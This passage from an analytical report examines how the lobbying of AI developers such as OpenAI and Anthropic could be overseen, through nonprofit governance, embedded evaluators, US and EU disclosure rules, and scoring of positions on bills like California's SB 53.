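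Neither Delaware's list of commitments nor the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) mentions lobbying. Not For Private Gain called the omission regrettable at the time and named lobbying as a decision in which profit might conflict with the mission.

An attorney general could still argue that the mission-only duty applies. The memorandum refers broadly to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", and whether to fight a law on safety testing sounds like such an issue. OpenAI would reply that the safety committee's listed powers concern how the company develops and deploys models, not what it tells legislators. OpenAI's reading seems to fit the text slightly better, but nobody has tested either reading in court.

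The foundation's directors must further the mission in everything they do, and they could replace company directors whose lobbying undermined it. Under the memorandum, the company must also give the foundation, free of charge, the staff time and resources it reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. So the foundation could take the gentler step of asking OpenAI's policy team for a full account of its lobbying, comparing it with the mission and publishing the result. This would be similar to a trade association review, except that the foundation could insist on it.

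The foundation may not want to. In November 2025 its board and the company's board had the same members with one exception, and the commitments require only two exceptions after a year. The foundation's directors would therefore mostly be reviewing lobbying that they had approved, or at least tolerated, as directors of the company. California requires annual training on their separate duties, which can remind them of this conflict but can't remove it.

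The foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI. Its 26% holding was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so a law that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost it $1.3 billion. It will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears that this incentive favours speed over caution, and the same incentive could also favour lobbying for light rules.

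Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. His reason overlooks the dismissal of Altman in 2023, which was surely an attempt to do so. But the attempt failed because staff and Microsoft opposed it, which supports his conclusion that the control was illusory. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked how it would preserve the foundation's independence.

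If the foundation neglects its duties, the public can't normally sue. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court and has shown a willingness to sue OpenAI, though over its safeguards.

The attorneys general could use their regular access to OpenAI much sooner than a lawsuit. The memorandum says that senior executives will be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and a committee of the foundation twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards its mission. An attorney general could easily put lobbying on the agenda of the next meeting. Demanding that OpenAI change its lobbying position would be far riskier, because the Constitution protects lobbying and OpenAI could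 accuse a state official of punishing it for opposing that state's bills.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent than the OpenAI Foundation in one respect. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they lose nothing personally if a law lowers its value. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus. Trustees can give advice and choose directors, but deciding which bills to support is strategy under almost any definition.

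The trust has used its power to appoint directors to Anthropic's board. It chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025 and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. Both are experienced executives, and Narasimhan comes from a heavily regulated industry. Their appointments don't show what the trustees think about lobbying, and trustees who agreed with Anthropic's policy positions would have no reason to do anything visible.

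A harder test would come if Anthropic began to oppose safety laws. The trustees could ask the directors they elected to intervene, and replace any who refused. Anthropic's stated public purpose is broad enough to justify this, but it could also justify doing nothing, because the founders could say that a bad law would harm humanity by giving the lead to a less careful developer. No attorney general supervises Anthropic as the arm of a charity, so if the trustees accepted that argument, outsiders would have little recourse beyond the shareholder lawsuits discussed earlier.

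### Could an embedded evaluator watch the lobbyists?

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations that set the scope of each one's work. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

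The same arrangement could in principle cover policy work. In its June statement, OpenAI asked people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly. An evaluator with access to the policy team could check whether the company's lobbyists tell legislators the same thing in private, which is very hard for outsiders to find out. The evaluator would need the drafts and amendments the company sends to officials, a record of its meetings, and its instructions to outside lobbyists. Waiting until after a vote to publish the findings would protect the company's negotiating position.

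Developers have less reason to accept outside evaluation of their lobbying than of their models. Technical evaluations help a developer sell its models and convince rivals that it is keeping its promises, whereas an evaluator of lobbying would mostly find things that embarrass the company. Company lawyers would also object, because showing outsiders confidential legal advice can forfeit the right to withhold it in a lawsuit, and OpenAI is already defending many lawsuits. The evaluators might not want the job either, because their expertise is in testing models and organizations with their own views on AI regulation would be awkward judges of a developer's views.

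Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority. A developer that disliked a report on its lobbying could decline to renew its agreement with the evaluators.

Even access to the company would not be enough. An evaluator at OpenAI in 2025 might have learned that Lehane gave advice when others were setting up Leading the Future. But the evaluator would not have seen how the group chose its targets, because its two leaders make those decisions alone, according to its spokesman. The evaluator also would have had no right to examine Brockman's bank account.

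## Disclosure laws and independent scoring of lobbying

*Silent Influence*, a study by the climate-technology nonprofit Danu Insight, examined what more than 8,500 listed companies disclose about their climate lobbying, according to Sustainability Online's *78% of firms disclose no information about their climate-related lobbying activities*. Trellis' *‘Profound’ secrecy in corporate climate lobbying exposed in AI-powered study* (2025) reports that Danu used language-processing software to search about 250,000 annual reports, disclosure statements and web pages. Danu then rated each company twice, with a top score of four points. One rating was for transparency about which policies the company lobbied on, by what means and for what outcome. The other was for governance, such as a process for keeping lobbying in line with the company's wider goals.

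Danu found that 78% of the companies disclosed nothing about climate lobbying and 75% showed no sign of governing it. Only 6% got full marks for transparency, and fewer than 1% did for governance.

The 78% probably overstates the secrecy, because some of these companies almost certainly do no climate lobbying. The ratings also measure openness rather than conduct. BP got full marks on both ratings, but a company could earn the same by describing in detail how it fought a carbon tax. Still, when S&P Global looked at 12,813 public companies in 2024, it similarly found that only 18% had a programme to align their lobbying with the Paris Agreement. InfluenceMap's survey found much more reporting, presumably because it looked at companies under more pressure.

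Most of the companies in Danu's study volunteered nothing, even though all of them had public shareholders. An AI developer without outside shareholders, or with founders who can outvote them, has even less reason to volunteer. Disclosure laws and independent scoring are promising because neither depends on the company's owners. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers any organization that employs lobbyists and spends more than a threshold amount on lobbying, currently $16,000 a quarter. It applies to OpenAI, as it did to Koch Industries. Anyone can download the reports and score them without the company's permission. Leippold and colleagues used 257,691 such reports to study climate lobbying.

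The reports contain too little information. Danu's founder, Thomas O'Neill, told Trellis that US law focuses on how much companies spend on lobbying rather than on what the money is for.

### Reading a developer's federal lobbying report

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 is five pages long, and many of its boxes are blank.

| Line on the form | What OpenAI entered | What a reader still can't tell |
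|---|---|---|
| 13. Expenses | $890,000 | How much went on each subject |
| 15. General issue | Codes for computers, copyright and science | Which subject mattered most |
| 16. Specific issues | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy | Which bills, and what OpenAI wanted |
| 17. Who was lobbied | Both houses of Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Labor departments | Which officials, and how often |
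| 18. Lobbyists | Four names, two of them also on copyright | What any of them asked for |

The Act requires companies to list bill numbers as far as practicable, but OpenAI listed none. On 11 December, during the quarter the report covers, President Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI. The report shows that OpenAI lobbied the White House on AI that quarter, but not whether it discussed the order or asked for it. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, lists the same five subjects for OpenAI's lobbying in the first quarter of 2026.

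Anthropic reveals more in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, which names seven lobbyists and about 14 bills, including the Chip Security Act, the annual defence authorization and two bills on military AI. It also lists the Pentagon's policy on acceptable uses of AI and "supply chain risk", the label at the centre of the company's dispute with the government. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Anthropic filed in April lists its lobbyists' past government jobs. One had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another a congressman's deputy chief of staff until January 2026.

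But Anthropic's longer list doesn't give its position on any bill. The usual entry, "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", could describe lobbying for or against a bill. Someone who knows that Anthropic favours export controls can guess what it wanted from the Chip Security Act, but the entry "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" is too general to support such a guess.

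The federal report also omits state lobbying, because each state keeps its own register. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 that spring with public support from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the bill does not appear in Anthropic's federal report. The federal form does not cover gifts to political groups either. Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action in February, about ten times what it spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

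Companies' reported lobbying totals may not be comparable, because the disclosure form lets them choose among three accounting methods, and the one based on section 162(e) of the tax code includes state and grassroots lobbying. A company's total also includes what it pays outside lobbying firms. Those firms file separately, so adding their figures to the company's counts the same money twice.

### How much lobbying there is

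Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent a record $1.2 million, according to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026). *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic spent more in six months than in all of 2025. The older technology companies still spend far more. Meta spent the most of them in the third quarter, $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

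The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Counting lobbyists instead of dollars shows how far AI lobbying extends beyond the developers. For the Public Citizen report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the House of Representatives' lobbying records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. The number of lobbyist-client pairs rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same three years.

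This method misses some lobbyists and inflates the role of others. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the search misses companies that write "energy infrastructure" when they mean data centres. It also counts someone who mentioned AI once in a year the same as someone who worked on nothing else. About 90% of the lobbyists matched on artificial intelligence itself, so the wider search terms don't distort the total much.

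Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the top 31. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, counted 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026 for six companies: Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

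Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their figures can't support that. The records don't show whether a lobbyist supports or opposes an audit law, for example, and Congress has other reasons for failing to pass bills. Public Citizen also campaigns for AI regulation, and its report ends with a list of principles for Congress.

Hillier had the same difficulty when trying to sort federal filings by subject for *Feeling the Elephant*. One firm that Microsoft paid $60,000 listed AI, cloud computing, supply-chain security, online liability and privacy in a single entry. A search for "safety" turned up filings on both child protection and misaligned AI. A search for federal preemption, the overriding of state laws, returned almost only filings about banks and other financial institutions.

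### Rules that ask for a company's position

The European Union's Transparency Register covers the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Registration is voluntary in name, but lobbyists need it for many meetings with senior officials. Registrants report their yearly lobbying costs as a range, the main EU proposals they follow and the associations they belong to. The Commission and members of the Parliament also disclose many of their meetings with lobbyists, which gives the public more information than US federal lobbying reports do. But the register does not require a company to state its position on those proposals either.

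European freedom-of-information rules partly make up for this. The European Commission released OpenAI's lobbying paper on request, and *Time* learned from it how the company had tried to soften the AI Act. Congress is exempt from the equivalent American law, so a paper that OpenAI gave to a senator would normally stay private.

The EU's corporate reporting rules come closer to what scorers need. Under the standards the Commission adopted in 2023, a company reports the main topics of its lobbying and, in brief, its main positions on them. The rules apply by size, so they cover large private companies as well as listed ones. InfluenceMap argues that mandatory reporting rules around the world should cover climate policy positions in the same way.

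Three things limit how useful these rules are for AI. First, a company may omit the topic if it judges it immaterial. Second, EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to exempt companies with 1,000 employees or fewer, or with annual turnover of €450 million or less, and the Commission has been simplifying the standards. Third, non-European groups with large EU sales come under separate standards, with first reports not due until 2029, so OpenAI and Anthropic may never have to state their positions this way.

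| | US federal report | EU Transparency Register | EU corporate reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers private companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, if large enough |
| Frequency | Quarterly | Yearly update | Yearly |
| Money | Total lobbying costs | Lobbying costs within a range | Political contributions |
| Bills or topics | Yes, often vaguely | Yes | Main topics |
| Position taken | No | No | Briefly, if the company judges it material |
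| Penalty or check | Fines, and prison for corrupt breaches | Removal from the register | Outside auditor |

Some American states already record lobbying positions better than Congress does. Colorado requires lobbyists to report whether a client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill. In California, companies can register a position with the legislature. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), a post drawing on the tracking site AI Lab Watch, used these records to show that Google had registered as "Oppose Unless Amended" on SB 1047, Meta as having "Concerns" and Anthropic as "Support If Amended". Congress could add Colorado's question to line 16 of the federal form with almost no extra work for anyone. Companies could evade the question by claiming to monitor every bill, but if that were untrue, they would at least have made a false statement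 in a legal filing.

No frontier AI law so far requires developers to disclose their lobbying positions. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but not how they lobbied on those bills. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. None of the prominent frontier proposals appears to require developers to disclose lobbying positions.

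### Why climate scorers have a benchmark

A scorer could learn from better records what a company asked for, but not whether the company should have asked for it. InfluenceMap scores each piece of evidence, such as a consultation response or an executive's speech, on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support for climate policy, then combines the scores. To do this, it needs a standard for what counts as good policy.

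A scorer of climate lobbying can work backwards from the Paris goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. In 2022 the IPCC estimated that emissions must fall by about 43% between 2019 and 2030, in pathways with little or no overshoot. A company that lobbies to delay a methane rule works against that cut, so the scorer can mark it down without inventing a climate policy.

The standard used to score climate lobbying is partly political. Governments chose the 1.5°C limit, and the IPCC's pathways leave room for argument over nuclear power, gas and carbon removal. Still, scientists can translate that political agreement into numbers. For AI, governments have not agreed on an acceptable chance of catastrophe, and even if they settled on one in a million, nobody could calculate whether meeting it would take yearly or monthly audits.

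According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. The three state laws, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and international approaches share these priorities. A scorer could use them as a partial benchmark and reasonably mark down any developer that fights such a requirement.

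But the benchmark would be low, and companies helped set it. Stein-Perlman's impression was that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were too weak to matter much, though he deferred to more hopeful experts. A developer could get full marks by endorsing these laws while lobbying against anything stronger.

### Two substitutes

Without a benchmark for good AI policy, a scorer can still compare a company's lobbying with its own public statements. The personal site jeanne-s tries this on OpenAI. It compares the company's 2026 policy plan, which calls for audits and incident reporting, with its opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, which would have required both. The comparison is fair, but the post goes too far in concluding that OpenAI opposes every binding rule, because the company went on to endorse SB 315. OpenAI could also answer that it objected to a state making the rules, not to the rules themselves. The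 post replies that "wait for better regulation" can never be proved wrong, because a company can reject each actual proposal as the wrong one.

The more serious problem is that a company can improve this score by saying less. Suppose the score is

consistent statements ÷ all statements tested

and a developer has made ten specific statements about risk, six of which match its lobbying. It scores 60%. If it withdraws the other four, it scores six out of six, or 100%, without changing its lobbying at all. Lawyers who worry about lawsuits over such statements would give it the same advice.

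A company that never warned about AI risk scores even better. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has called warnings of extreme AI risk "distraction tactics", so Mistral could oppose every law on catastrophic risk and remain consistent. A scorer can reduce the problem by counting withdrawn statements for, say, five years, and by refusing to score a company that has made too few statements. That would stop a developer from improving its score by deleting statements, though it would also penalize one that had honestly changed its mind.

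The other substitute is a published list of policies, such as incident reporting, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The scorer marks each company on whether it supports or opposes each policy. Companies get no credit for staying silent, and Mistral gets no credit for consistency.

The weakness is that a company's score depends on who writes the list. A group that wants a pause in AI development would write a different list from a group worried about discrimination, and a company with a bad score could dismiss it as a measure of disagreement with the scorer. A company could also earn credit without giving anything up by supporting an audit law that is certain to pass, or one that is certain to fail, as the oil industry did with a carbon tax.

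### Scoring three developers on SB 53

The positions below come mainly from Stein-Perlman and two editions of a Future of Life Institute indicator, *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) and *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The positions on SB 315 come from its 2026 update.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Overriding state laws (2025) |
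|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then said benefits likely outweighed costs | Endorsed | Policy chief critical | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Disputed | None recorded in 2025, later supportive | Endorsed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups urged a veto | Trade group opposed | Supported, with light federal rules |
| Meta | Opposed | Disputed | Trade groups opposed | Trade group opposed | Supported |
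| xAI | Elon Musk endorsed | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded | None recorded |

SB 53 is a useful test because the two sets of records conflict on it. Positions on the bill can be scored +2 for clear endorsement, +1 for qualified support, 0 for no position, −1 for asking to weaken or replace it, and −2 for clear opposition.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute's record | Score | Stein-Perlman's record | Score |
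|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed | +2 | Supports | +2 |
| OpenAI | No public stance | 0 | Opposes | −2 |
| Meta | No public stance | 0 | "A step in" the right direction | +1 |

Anthropic comes first either way. OpenAI and Meta tie on one record and are three points apart on the other.

The disagreement over OpenAI concerns its August 2025 letter to California's governor, which urged the state to harmonize with federal and international frameworks instead of adding its own requirements. A score of −1 seems fairest, since SB 53 was the main frontier safety bill before the legislature at the time and OpenAI was asking the state to accept something else in its place. A literal reader would record no position because the letter didn't name the bill. Meta's quotation deserves its +1, though a stricter scorer might halve it because Meta spoke up only after the legislature had passed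 the bill.

That leaves Anthropic on +2, Meta on +1 and OpenAI on −1. All three have belonged to TechNet, which argued that SB 53 was too broad and could expose trade secrets. Deducting half a point from each for this membership gives +1.5, +0.5 and −1.5. The order doesn't change, but the deduction would matter in a comparison with a developer outside TechNet.

A scorer who compared the letter with OpenAI's own statements could pass or fail the company, depending on which statement they chose. The letter fits OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules but fits badly with Altman's calls for regulation.

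No one should judge a developer on one law, but a score that combines several laws depends on how they are weighted, and defensible weightings can give opposite signs. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (−2) and endorsed SB 315 (+2), which averages to 0 if the bills count equally. The average is −0.67 if SB 1047 counts double because it was more contested, and +0.67 if SB 315 counts double because it is more recent.

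Silence also distorts the average. The only position in xAI's row is Musk's endorsement of SB 1047. xAI scores the maximum of +2 and beats Anthropic if the average includes only the positions it has taken, but it scores 0.4 if the average includes all five columns and counts silence as 0. Counting silence as 0 is better, because a company that stays quiet while its rivals argue over a bill hasn't supported it.

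Scoring could still work. Two scorers who agreed on their rules in advance, read the original letters and published their reasons would probably disagree much less than these records do. They would need to disagree less, because the two people who labelled articles for Birhane and colleagues' study of regulatory capture seldom chose the same labels.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the closest thing to an InfluenceMap for AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic scored highest with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

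Lobbying is one of those 37 indicators. The institute collects each company's public statements, consultation responses and trade association positions on safety laws, and gives them to the reviewers as evidence for grading an area called information sharing. That area has nine other indicators, including whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it signed the EU's code of practice. Reviewers weight the indicators as they like and give a single grade for the whole area.

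| Company | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ |
| OpenAI | B− |
| Google DeepMind | B− |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | D− |

Readers can't work out a company's lobbying score from these grades. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and Google's trade association opposed it, yet both companies got a B−. OpenAI may have lost marks for its earlier record, Google may have gained marks for transparency, or the reviewers may have given lobbying little weight.

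The index's written findings are more direct, concluding that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and legislative positions. They advise OpenAI and Google to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. The index thus identifies a gap between what companies say and what they do, but it doesn't measure how wide the gap is or whether it is closing.

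The index also illustrates the difficulty with lists. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, organized that statement, so companies can earn credit for joining its campaign. The independent reviewers make this less troubling, but they choose from indicators that the institute selected.

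Its record of positions also needs improvement. The 2026 edition still listed OpenAI and Meta as having no public stance on SB 53, about nine months after Stein-Perlman published Meta's comment and classed OpenAI as an opponent. His post records positions without grading them, and he is an open critic of the companies.

The institute already gathers most of the evidence that a separate lobbying grade would need. To produce one, it would have to publish its scoring rules, decide how to treat silence and trade associations, and update the record as bills progress. It could do this without any company's cooperation. But the grade would cover only what developers do in public, and Stein-Perlman's impression is that they oppose regulation more strongly in private.
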